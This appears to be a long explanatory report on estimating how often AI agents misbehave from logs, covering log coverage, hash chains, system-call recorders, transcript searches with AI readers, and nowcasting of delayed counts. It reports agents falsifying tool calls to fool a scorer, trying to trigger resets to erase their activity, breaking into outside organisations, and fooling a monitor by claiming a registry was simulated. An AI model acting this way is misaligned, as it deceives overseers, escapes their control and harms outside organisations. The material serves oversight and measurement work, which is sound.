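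To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from the other known times and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These tests make the method look better than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had another known time close by. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were off by at most a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to show in which hour the attack grew, but often not which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

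Some of the gaps came from resets. Each agent worked in a container, a separate environment for running its code. Resetting a container returned it to an earlier state and erased the agent's most recent activity from the transcript. The agent's messages on the board survived because they were stored on another machine. The investigators used a different method from the message tracing to estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

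Sequence numbers would reveal a gap like this only if the counter were outside the container. A counter inside it would return to its earlier value along with everything else, so the numbering would show no gap.

The erased stretches may also have been atypical, because some agents deliberately tried to trigger resets to wipe their recent activity. A successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened. The investigators were relatively confident that none had succeeded by 13 July, since the agents had tried hard and had a long history of failures.

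### Entries that agents falsified

A false entry doesn't lower coverage, because the event still appears to be in the log. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls, where the transcript did not match what had happened, in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool this scorer, not people.

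All of the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. But 96 is a minimum, because the search that produced this number missed several cases they already knew about. Many more agents were interested in tampering than succeeded at it. At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The investigators looked for subtler falsification and for entries that agents had edited or deleted afterwards. They found no successful case of either, but could not rule them out. They also argue that tampering without leaving a trace is so far beyond the crude tests they saw that they would expect to see some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied. It is weaker for 13 to 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents got into more of its systems, because the investigators had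 no transcripts of that activity.

The 7% is a share of transcripts, not of entries. Most of the transcripts were extremely long and the falsification was small in scale, so these findings don't justify rejecting the general account of the attack. They are still a reason not to base an important claim on a single tool result that no other record supports.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

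Cryptography can show whether someone has changed a log since its entries were written. A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short string of characters, called its hash. If the data changes even slightly, so does the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each entry is stored with a hash that also covers the one before:

hash of entry k = H(entry k, hash of entry k − 1)

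If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the stored one. They can calculate a new hash for it, but then entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the chain is not enough protection by itself.

The recorder signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An attacker without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries, but could still cut off the end of the log, because the remaining entries would form a valid hash chain. Storing the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach guards against this.

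He and Yu combine these methods, signing entries in batches. With 256 entries per batch, this adds about 0.67 bytes per entry to an average of 18.4 bytes, so storage is little reason to leave it out. Their prototype detected all 500 alterations to stored data in their tests, but they tested it themselves, and an attacker might try something they did not.

Their guarantee also assumes that the recorder and its secret key are safe. If an attacker takes over the machine running the recorder, the attacker can sign false entries, and every check will still pass. Even if the recorder is secure, a signature can't show that the information it received was true. If the coding agent's file tool reports that it wrote to the assigned folder when it wrote somewhere else, the recorder will sign the false report and add it to the chain.

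The falsified tool calls that the investigators found in OpenAI's transcripts were already false when they were recorded, so signing the transcripts would not have exposed them. But a hash chain could have helped show whether agents edited entries later. If OpenAI had stored the latest hashes every few minutes where its agents could not reach them, the investigators could have checked the transcripts they received against those hashes.

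### Records from outside the agent

To detect a false entry, someone needs a record that doesn't depend on what the agent's own software reports. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a recorder that runs the agent in a small virtual machine and logs the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to another computer.

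In one test task, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. It ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, an online database of publications. The transcript has one entry for this, while AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to Crossref.

They also describe a more serious case, in which someone has hidden a malicious script in the agent's instructions. The transcript shows that the agent ran one script, which finished successfully. The operating system's record shows the script opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an unknown server. Every entry in the transcript is true, but someone who read nothing else would not notice a problem.

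Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. Among tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and had read the files used for grading in 7%. In a separate evaluation with malicious instructions, AgentSpy's general rules caught four of the five kinds of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%, or 700 false alarms a day for a company with 10,000 sessions a day. The recorder did not slow the agents by a statistically significant amount.

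An operating system's record also has gaps. AgentSpy leaves out most calls that act on a file that is already open, so it can show that a program opened a file for writing but not what the program wrote. The record doesn't include the agent's instructions or reasoning, so it can't show whether someone had approved the write. Because AgentSpy records from inside the virtual machine, an agent that gained full control of that machine might be able to turn off the recording.

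For the coding agent, a record like this would fill the main gap in the repository host's list, which leaves out purely local writes. The owner could take 50 file writes from the operating system's record, look for them in the agent's log and calculate a separate coverage figure for local writes.

A record kept by another organisation is harder for the agent or its operator to alter. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's transcripts supported this. A fault or falsification on one side would not easily explain that agreement. But Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems, and it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agents were trying to achieve.

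The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data, because they could not search its infrastructure directly and had to request each set of records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Their sampling gives good reason to think they received records of most of the board's activity, but it is much weaker evidence about anything that left no trace on the board.

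### How long to keep the records

All of these checks require the log to still exist. Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, and organisations that use them, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

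The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that a Claude break-in in January 2026 went undetected until August. A company that deleted its logs after the legal minimum of six months would have lost the transcript by the end of July, before anyone found the incident. The Act would probably not have covered this transcript, though, because the run tested an early model and the Act generally exempts testing before a system is on the market.

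Deleting logs early also makes recognition lags look shorter. If the coding agent's company deletes transcripts after 30 days, its reviewers cannot confirm a case from an older transcript. Every lag they measure will be under 30 days, so 30 days may seem long enough to keep transcripts.

Checking the log requires other records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give them to incident investigators on request. The owner of the coding agent should also ask how long the repository host keeps its list of writes. If the host deletes the list after a week, nobody can use it to check whether last month's log is complete.

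A company might replace old transcripts with summaries to save space. He and Yu give a simple proof that this always loses something. If two different logs have the same summary, at least one question has a different answer for each log, and nobody can answer it from the summary. For example, a summary of the coding agent's sessions might list the number of files changed in each one. The owner could not tell from that summary which of those files were outside the assigned repository.

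## Searching stored logs for a behaviour

Even a complete log has to be searched for cases of the behaviour. The coding agent's log has 9,000 of Monday's 10,000 sessions, and reviewers read only the ones that a filter flags, so the owner's list of 20 confirmed cases for Monday may not include every case in the log. If the log contains 25, the owner can't tell which sessions hold the other five, but can estimate how many cases this kind of search misses.

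### From a question to a list of cases

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for such searches that starts with defining the question and reading some transcripts by hand. In the paper's example, models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking tasks. Some of the low-scoring transcripts showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous", so the question narrowed from low scores in general to how often agents refuse. The coding agent's owner has already defined what counts as a case, but reading 30 transcripts might still show that the agent changes files in several ways, including through build scripts, where the file's name never appears in the transcript.

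Filtering transcripts before a search can easily remove ones that matter. Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and incomplete runs, which is sensible for a study of why models fail at tasks. Doing the same in a search for stray writes would be risky, because an agent that fills the disk or overwrites its own settings may not finish its session.

The next step is to screen the chosen transcripts by machine. Dubois and colleagues first tried a filter that looked for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed clear ones that were worded differently, so they had a language model read each transcript and sort it into one of four categories. But some language models start doing the task in the transcript instead of assessing it, some report content that isn't there, and many struggle with long transcripts. The paper recommends telling the model plainly that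 its job is to assess, making it cite the lines it relies on, and splitting long transcripts into pieces. It notes that much of this advice comes from informal experience rather than systematic research.

Reading every session with a language model is expensive, so the coding company first filters them with a simple rule. The rule selects any session in which a command mentions a path outside the repository, which leaves 900 of the 9,000 sessions and 24 of the 25 cases. The model reads those 900 and flags 110, including 20 of the 24 cases. The sensitivity of the whole search is therefore 24/25 × 20/24 = 80%. A better model could not recover the case that the rule missed, so the rule should err towards selecting too many sessions.

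OpenAI also monitors its models in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes scan a model's internal activity for patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and agents can then read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

Finally, people check the flagged sessions. At the coding company they read all 110, but if there were 10,000 they might read a random few hundred and estimate the rest. They confirm 20 cases and reject 90 false alarms, such as temporary files and writes that the operating system refused. The *specificity* of a search is the share of sessions without a case that it leaves unflagged. This search flagged 90 of the 8,975 sessions without a case, or about 1%, so its specificity is about 99%.

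### Measuring what the search misses

Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not missed cases. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend also reading a sample of transcripts that the search did not flag. A simple random sample is unlikely to help much when the behaviour is rare. The coding agent's log has five cases among its 8,890 unflagged sessions, so a random sample of 200 would have an 89% chance of missing all five.

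The owner can find missed cases more efficiently by sampling where they are more likely. The rule flagged 790 sessions that the language model then cleared, and these contain four of the five missed cases. A random 200 of them would contain one missed case on average.

The owner can also estimate the search's sensitivity by inserting one stray write into a copy of each of 50 ordinary transcripts and running the search on them. If it flags 40, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. This estimate applies only to cases like the planted ones. If all 50 writes use the agent's file tool, the test doesn't measure how well the search finds writes made by build scripts.

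For this behaviour, the owner can also collect real examples. A recorder in the operating system could list every file write on one machine for a month, and the owner could then check how many of the stray writes the search had flagged. Behaviours that depend on intent, such as deceiving a user, have no similar record, so people have to label them by hand, and they often disagree.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a search on examples that nobody used to develop it. If the owner keeps adjusting the filter until it catches all 50 planted cases, its results on those cases no longer show how well it would do on new ones.

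Accuracy can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. The company's search makes 95 mistakes in 9,000 sessions (90 false alarms and five missed cases), so it is 98.9% accurate, even though it misses a fifth of the cases and is wrong about four out of five sessions it flags. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate. For rare behaviours, the owner should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that a search for rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should concentrate on avoiding missed cases, since people can easily weed out false alarms.

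### Correcting the count

The flagged sessions are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

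On Monday the search flagged 110 of 9,000 sessions, or 1.22%. The true share is therefore (0.0122 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.28%, which is 25 sessions. The owner could get this estimate without anyone reading Monday's flagged transcripts, provided the search's sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.99) were already known.

The result depends heavily on the specificity, however, because most of the flagged sessions are false alarms.

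| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated cases on Monday |
|---|---|
| 98.7% | −9 |
| 98.8% | 3 |
| 99.0% | 25 |
| 99.2% | 48 |

A negative estimate of the number of cases usually means that the specificity figure is slightly wrong or that chance produced fewer false alarms than expected. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points, the owner would need about 9,500 sessions that people had checked and found clean, more than a full day's log contains.

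It is much easier to have people read the 110 flagged sessions. If they make no mistakes, they remove all the false alarms, and the formula reduces to the number of confirmed cases divided by the sensitivity: 20 ÷ 0.80 = 25. The sensitivity is uncertain, though, and its limits from the planted cases, 67% and 89%, give a range of 23 to 30. This range does not allow for chance in how many cases the search found.

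These 25 cases are only those in the log. If the 1,000 missing sessions had cases at the same rate, Monday's total was about 28. Correcting only for the missing sessions would give the owner 22.

The correction raises every day's count but doesn't change the trend, as long as the search works equally well each day. Dividing 20, 20, 16 and 12 by 0.80 gives 25, 25, 20 and 15, which is the same proportional fall. But if someone switched the filter to a different language model on Wednesday, its sensitivity could have dropped that day, lowering the counts even if the agent had not changed. Dubois and colleagues say the whole filter needs retesting whenever its model changes.

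### What an empty search shows

Suppose the owner also searches Monday's sessions for a worse behaviour, the agent deleting another team's repository, and finds no cases. The true rate could be zero, or low enough that no case happened to turn up.

If each session independently has a probability p of containing a case, the probability of finding no cases in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so any higher rate would produce an empty result less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 9,000 sessions, the bound is 0.033%.

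That would be correct if the search found every case. With a sensitivity of 80%, searching 9,000 sessions is as informative as searching 7,200 perfectly, so the bound becomes 3/(n × sensitivity) = 3/7,200, or 0.042%. The owner can report that the agent probably deletes another team's repository in fewer than about four of every 10,000 sessions. If the sensitivity were 20%, the bound would be 0.17%, and if it hadn't been measured, the owner could not give a bound. The sensitivity should also be measured on planted deletions, because a filter that finds stray writes well may still miss many deleted repositories.

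The bound also depends on the sessions being independent. If the 9,000 sessions came from 30 customers and deletions happened only under certain customers' settings, the search would be more like a sample of 30 than of 9,000. Even if none of the 30 customers had deletions, up to about 10% of all customers could still have settings that cause them.

Very low rates take a long time to establish. To show that deletions happen in fewer than one session in a million, the owner would need to search 3.75 million sessions and find none. At 9,000 logged sessions a day, that is more than a year of records, and the company will almost certainly have changed the agent's configuration by then.

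### Anthropic's searches for break-ins

Anthropic began its review of cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found all three incidents it reported that month, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six attacked the same company. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion on its own.

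The fourth incident, from January, was in the set of transcripts that Anthropic's AI agent had left out of the search. This failure differs from overlooking a case in a transcript that the search has read. In July nothing screened the transcript of the January incident, so a more capable reader would have made no difference. Both kinds of failure lower the sensitivity of a search of the whole record:

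overall sensitivity = share of cases in the transcripts searched × share of those cases found

Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known, an overall sensitivity of 75%. It missed the fourth because that incident was not in the transcripts searched. Four incidents are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they show that the choice of transcripts needed fixing.

The usual tests can fail to reveal this problem. If the coding agent's owner plants cases among transcripts already selected for the search, the search will still find 80% of them even if the selection left out half the log. The owner should plant the cases in the storage system before anyone selects transcripts, and compare the number of transcripts searched with the number of sessions the company's scheduler started. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found a similar gap by tracing messages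 from the agents' board back to transcripts.

Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous capabilities), many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts). An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

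The wider search makes another large omission much less likely. It is weaker evidence about cases that Claude might have read and misjudged. The search found all four known incidents, but by the Wilson formula its sensitivity could still be as low as about 51%. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since earlier searches had already found them. The result also doesn't limit how many milder cases there could be.

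A useful rate of further incidents would count only the runs in which Claude had a live internet connection. Many of the 481 million transcripts probably come from runs in which it had no route to the internet and so no opportunity to break into anything. Applying the 3/n rule to all of them therefore would not justify concluding that further incidents happen in fewer than one run in 160 million.

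### How far to trust AI readers

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to study roughly 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed large groups of sub-agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

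The investigators describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents made a number of errors and poor judgments that people did not catch for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain. Checking was hard because the reports were long and confusing, and short transcript extracts rarely made sense without context. The classifier that sorted the agents' messages was also so poor at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

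The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its summaries described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look more impressive than it was. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them.

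Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public package registry. The model's reasoning included a claim that the registry was part of a simulation, and the monitor treated it as true. The wider scan found that incident, so one AI system can miss a transcript that another flags.

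One possible remedy is to hide the agent's reasoning from the reader. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from that run one at a time, without what came before. The copies were much more likely than the model in the original run to take the results as signs of a real system. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that intent often appears in the reasoning before any action reveals it, so a reader without the reasoning could miss it. A company could run one reader with the reasoning and another without it, and have people look at the transcripts on which the two readers disagree.

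Whether a file lies outside the repository is a matter of fact, so the coding agent's account of it should make little difference. An AI reader is more likely to be misled about whether someone had approved the write. If the agent writes in its reasoning that a shared settings file "is part of this task", the reader may repeat that as fact. The reviewers therefore ask the team that owns the file, which is slow but doesn't depend on the agent's view.

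Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic about AI readers. They argue that using one AI system to judge another does more than move the problem up a level, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is mostly reasoning rather than evidence, but the Hugging Face investigation partly supports it. The investigators found AI agents unreliable at explaining what had happened, but the agent that traced messages to their source did well at that narrow task, where people could check its answer.

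Kirgis and colleagues used AI readers to look for flaws in a test of airline customer-service agents. The readers proposed tasks that seemed to have faulty answers or instructions, and people then checked each one. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. A model's score was the share of tasks it got right five times out of five, and removing the flawed tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. This shows that AI readers can find important problems, but it doesn't measure how many they miss.

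Dubois and colleagues compared their refusal filter with human labels on 400 samples and found an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of flagged items that are real cases, and a score this high means that both were at least 99.6%. The paper mentions both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 when reporting this result, so it is unclear which model read the samples.

The result probably doesn't carry over to stray writes. The researchers describe refusal as relatively objective, and it can be common. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents based on nine models, found that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts. If 10% of the coding agent's sessions contained stray writes, about 90% of the sessions flagged by the company's search would contain them, given its current sensitivity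 and specificity. At the actual rate of 0.28%, about 18% of flagged sessions do.

In November 2025, NIST (2025), the American standards agency, listed the reliability of AI transcript review as an important area for further work. Dubois and colleagues say it is still unknown how reliability declines in longer transcripts and how much results vary between runs of the same filter on the same log. To know how well its search works, a company therefore has to test it on its own logs.

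Cost limits how much anyone can test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of it went on analysing the message board. At the same price, reading all 9,000 of the coding agent's logged sessions would cost about $2.8 million a day. Ten-minute coding sessions would be far cheaper to read than transcripts with millions of tokens, but reading 900 of them instead of 9,000 would still save a meaningful amount of money.

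### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI's search for other unauthorised activity by its agents is much larger. Searching the 50 petabytes of records costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Three months at that rate would cost about $46 million. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the review has not gone as fast as the company would have liked.

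Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same figure on 23 October and describes the review as continuing. "More than 100" is too vague to show how many more affected organisations OpenAI found in those four weeks. The share of the 50 petabytes searched so far, and the number of cases found in that share, would be a better measure of progress.

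Other counts are very different. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

These figures can't be compared directly, because one counts organisations notified, another counts incidents that a state alleges in a lawsuit, and the largest covers more than one company. Mills's sources also counted failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. None of these totals shows how often OpenAI's agents do such things without a definition of an incident and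 the number of runs searched.

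## Estimating events that have not yet been recorded

Reviewers have not finished with the sessions from Wednesday and Thursday, so the counts of 16 and 12 are probably too low. By Friday evening, Thursday's count will have risen, and Friday's will be the low one. Because the latest counts are always incomplete, an agent whose behavior has not changed will seem to have started improving a day or two ago.

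Disease statistics have the same problem. In early August 2022, leaders of New York City's health department looked at a daily chart of mpox cases that was not adjusted for delays, and asked whether the outbreak had peaked. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* (Rohrer, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the completed records, which show that it had. But the chart would have dipped at the end either way, because some recent cases had not yet been recorded.

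### The reporting triangle

A *reporting triangle* sorts cases by the day they happened and how long they took to be recorded. At the end of Thursday, the coding agent's triangle looks like this.

| Day of session | Confirmed the same day | One day later | Two days later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 11 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 6 | ? | 16 |
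| Thursday | 12 | ? | ? | 12 |

The known numbers form a triangle, with a corner cut off here because no case takes longer than two days. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes nowcasting as filling in the missing numbers to turn the triangle into a square.

The owner can compare the counts in the first column (9, 11, 10, 12) without any estimate, because they all had the same time to accumulate. They show no fall, but the comparison is fair only if reviewers work at the same pace each day. In autumn 2021, Germany tied its COVID-19 restrictions to first-day hospitalisation figures of this kind. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that the first-day figure included over 75% of the eventual total in Bremen but less than half in Saxony. The same first-day figure could therefore mean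 a much worse situation in Saxony than in Bremen.

To estimate the missing numbers, suppose reviewers will eventually confirm N cases for a given day, and that they normally confirm a share F of cases by the age that day has now reached. The expected count so far is N × F, so

estimated final count = count so far / F

Last month F was 60% at the end of the day of the session and 80% a day later. One reviewer has since gone on holiday, so the owner measures F again using last week's sessions. Reviewers confirmed 140 cases from those sessions, 70 on the same day, 42 the next day and 28 the day after that. F is now 50% at the end of the day of the session, 80% a day later and 100% a day after that.

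| Day of session | Confirmed so far | F | Estimated final count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 100% | 20 | 4.5 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 100% | 20 | 4.5 |
| Wednesday | 16 | 80% | 20 | 5.0 |
| Thursday | 12 | 50% | 24 | 6.9 |

The standard error is how far such an estimate typically falls, by chance, from the agent's underlying daily average. Counts of rare, independent events vary by about their square root, so a count of 12 varies by about 3.5, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that to a standard error of about 7. The 95% range for Thursday is roughly 10 to 38, which is too wide to show a fall or a rise. With last month's 60%, Thursday's estimate would have been 20. The drop from 60% to 50% could itself be partly chance, given samples of this size.

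A real improvement would also be hard to detect on the day it happened. If the agent strayed half as often, the owner would expect five confirmed cases by midnight instead of ten, but an agent that hadn't changed would also produce five or fewer on about 7% of days. Waiting one more day would reduce the standard error of Thursday's estimate from about 7 to between 5 and 6.

Pooling the four days gives a more precise estimate. The list contains all of the cases from two days, 80% from a third and half from a fourth, or the equivalent of 3.3 complete days. The average is 68/3.3 = 20.6 cases a day, with a standard error of 2.5. Pooling assumes a constant rate, which fits the counts well. At 20.6 cases a day, the owner would expect the list on Thursday night to contain 20.6, 20.6, 16.5 and 10.3 cases from the four days, close to the actual 20, 20, 16 and 12.

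This figure still includes only cases that the company's ordinary review will eventually confirm. Dividing it by the log's coverage (0.9) and the search's sensitivity (0.8) gives about 29 cases per 10,000 sessions, with a range of roughly 20 to 37 after allowing for chance in the counts and in the measured corrections. The uncorrected figure for Thursday was 12.

### When the usual delay no longer applies

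The correction is least reliable when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose the agent produced 40 cases on Thursday, twice the usual number, and the extra flagged transcripts slowed the reviewers so much that they confirmed only 30% of the cases the same day. The list would again have 12 cases for Thursday and the correction would again give 24, so the estimate would barely show the doubling.

In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most of the nowcasts that Wolffram and colleagues were collecting came out too low. The national estimate was also too low after the Easter weekend of 2022, when fewer reports than usual had arrived. In Bremen the estimates were too high because officials removed a batch of apparently faulty entries, which made the final count lower than the first one.

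Delays can also differ between groups of cases. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), a study of a database of political violence, finds that delays differ substantially between African countries. At the coding company, cases that need an answer from another team take far longer than the rest. If these made up half of Thursday's cases instead of a quarter, the usual 50% would be too high for that day.

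A special review can also distort the estimated delays. If investigators reread last week's sessions and found 30 more cases, reviewers would have confirmed only 70 of 170 the same day, or 41%, and Thursday's estimate would rise from 24 to 29. The higher estimate would be right only if someone were going to reread Thursday's sessions just as carefully. It could also count the same cases twice. At a sensitivity of 80%, the ordinary search should have missed about 35 cases last week, so the 30 are probably among those the owner already allows for by dividing by 0.8.

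Cases that nobody ever records have no column in the triangle, so a better model of the delay will not bring them back.

### Estimating delays from an unfinished record

Of this week's 68 confirmed cases, 42, or 62%, were confirmed the same day. If the owner had measured the delays from these cases alone, dividing Thursday's count so far by 62% would have given an estimate of 19 cases instead of 24.

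The owner used only older sessions earlier because the slow cases from Wednesday and Thursday are not on the list yet. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) calls this bias *right truncation*, meaning that the data leave out delays that have not had time to finish. Here it would lower the estimated average delay from 0.7 days to 0.5.

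The owner can still use this week's list by comparing only rows old enough to have the later count. The combined count for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday grew from 30 cases on the day itself to 48 a day later, a factor of 1.6. The count for Monday and Tuesday grew from 32 after one day to 40 after two, a factor of 1.25. Applying both factors to Thursday gives 12 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 24, and applying the second to Wednesday gives 16 × 1.25 = 20.

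*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains that insurers use growth factors from past claims to estimate how many claims customers have incurred but not yet reported. Insurers call this method the *chain ladder*. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) bases its correction for infection data on the same principle, that only records old enough to include a long delay provide evidence of how common long delays are.

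The triangle also has to cover the longest delays that matter. In Germany, the hospitalisation figures still grew by more than 3% after 70 days. Most teams in the study by Wolffram and colleagues allowed for delays of only about 40 days, and their estimates were slightly too low. One team later reran its model with a limit of 80 days and got better estimates.

When a case's delay exceeds the limit, the model in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* assigns it the longest allowed delay, whereas *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) recommends leaving the case out, because relabelling it can bias the result. For the coding agent's owner, the choice hardly matters as long as no case takes longer than two days, but it would matter if a backlog caused longer delays.

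### Bayesian nowcasts and their accuracy

Dividing by F treats each day separately, although the agent on Thursday is probably much like the agent on Wednesday. A Bayesian nowcast can use that. It starts with a range of plausible values for everything unknown and narrows the range as data arrive. The Bavarian model has two parts, the expected number of cases on each day, λₜ, and the probability pₜ,d that a case from day t takes d days to arrive:

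expected count for day t and delay d = λₜ × pₜ,d

A computer finds many combinations of λ and p that fit the known part of the triangle. For each combination, it simulates the missing numbers, as *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) describes. The spread of the simulated totals gives a range for Thursday's final count.

*Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) links each day's expected number to the previous day's. With such a link, the estimate of Thursday's underlying rate would fall between the 24 estimated from Thursday's cases alone and the about 20 of the days before. The fewer cases Thursday has, the more the estimate depends on the neighbouring days. The link makes the estimate steadier but slower to show a sudden real change.

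The owner can test a nowcast by going back to an earlier Thursday, making an estimate from only the cases that were on the list that night, and comparing it with the final count. The company needs to have kept the date of every confirmation to reconstruct the old list. A good nowcast has a small average error, and its 95% ranges contain the final count about 95% of the time.

Rohrer and colleagues tested the method of McGough and colleagues on New York's mpox data. They reconstructed what the health department would have known on each of ten Wednesdays and made 50 estimates of daily diagnoses for recent weekdays. The 95% range contained the final number for 48 of them, and the average error was about nine cases a day. Some ranges were very wide, though. One for 16 August went up to 252 diagnoses, in a month that averaged 47 a day.

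Estimates by the day symptoms began were worse. The typical delay was ten days rather than four, a quarter of patients had no recorded date, and the 95% ranges contained the final number only 84% of the time. Most of these estimates were too high, possibly because delays were getting shorter and the model was slow to adjust. The department did not start its daily nowcasts until 19 September, more than a month after its leaders asked about the peak.

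Tests on old data can make a method look better than it is, because the analysts have no deadline and the data have already been cleaned. Wolffram and colleagues therefore registered their plan in advance and collected estimates from eight teams every day from November 2021 to April 2022. Most models had about 80% less error than the uncorrected figures, and the best had about 90% less. The error measure penalised ranges that were too wide and those that missed the final figure.

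Almost all of the teams' ranges were too narrow. The two models with the most realistic ranges based them on the size of their own past errors. One of them was a simple multiplication method much like the owner's, and it narrowly had the best overall score of any model across the German states, although its central estimates were not especially accurate. The coding company can therefore reasonably start with the simple correction and a record of how far off it has been.

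After an earlier test, New York's health department changed its model to allow for more variation than independent cases would produce, according to *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*. It also stopped publishing estimates for weekends, which the model did not handle properly. Allowing for extra variation would probably suit the coding agent too, because one badly worded instruction from a customer could cause five stray writes in an afternoon.

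### When the correct labels arrive late

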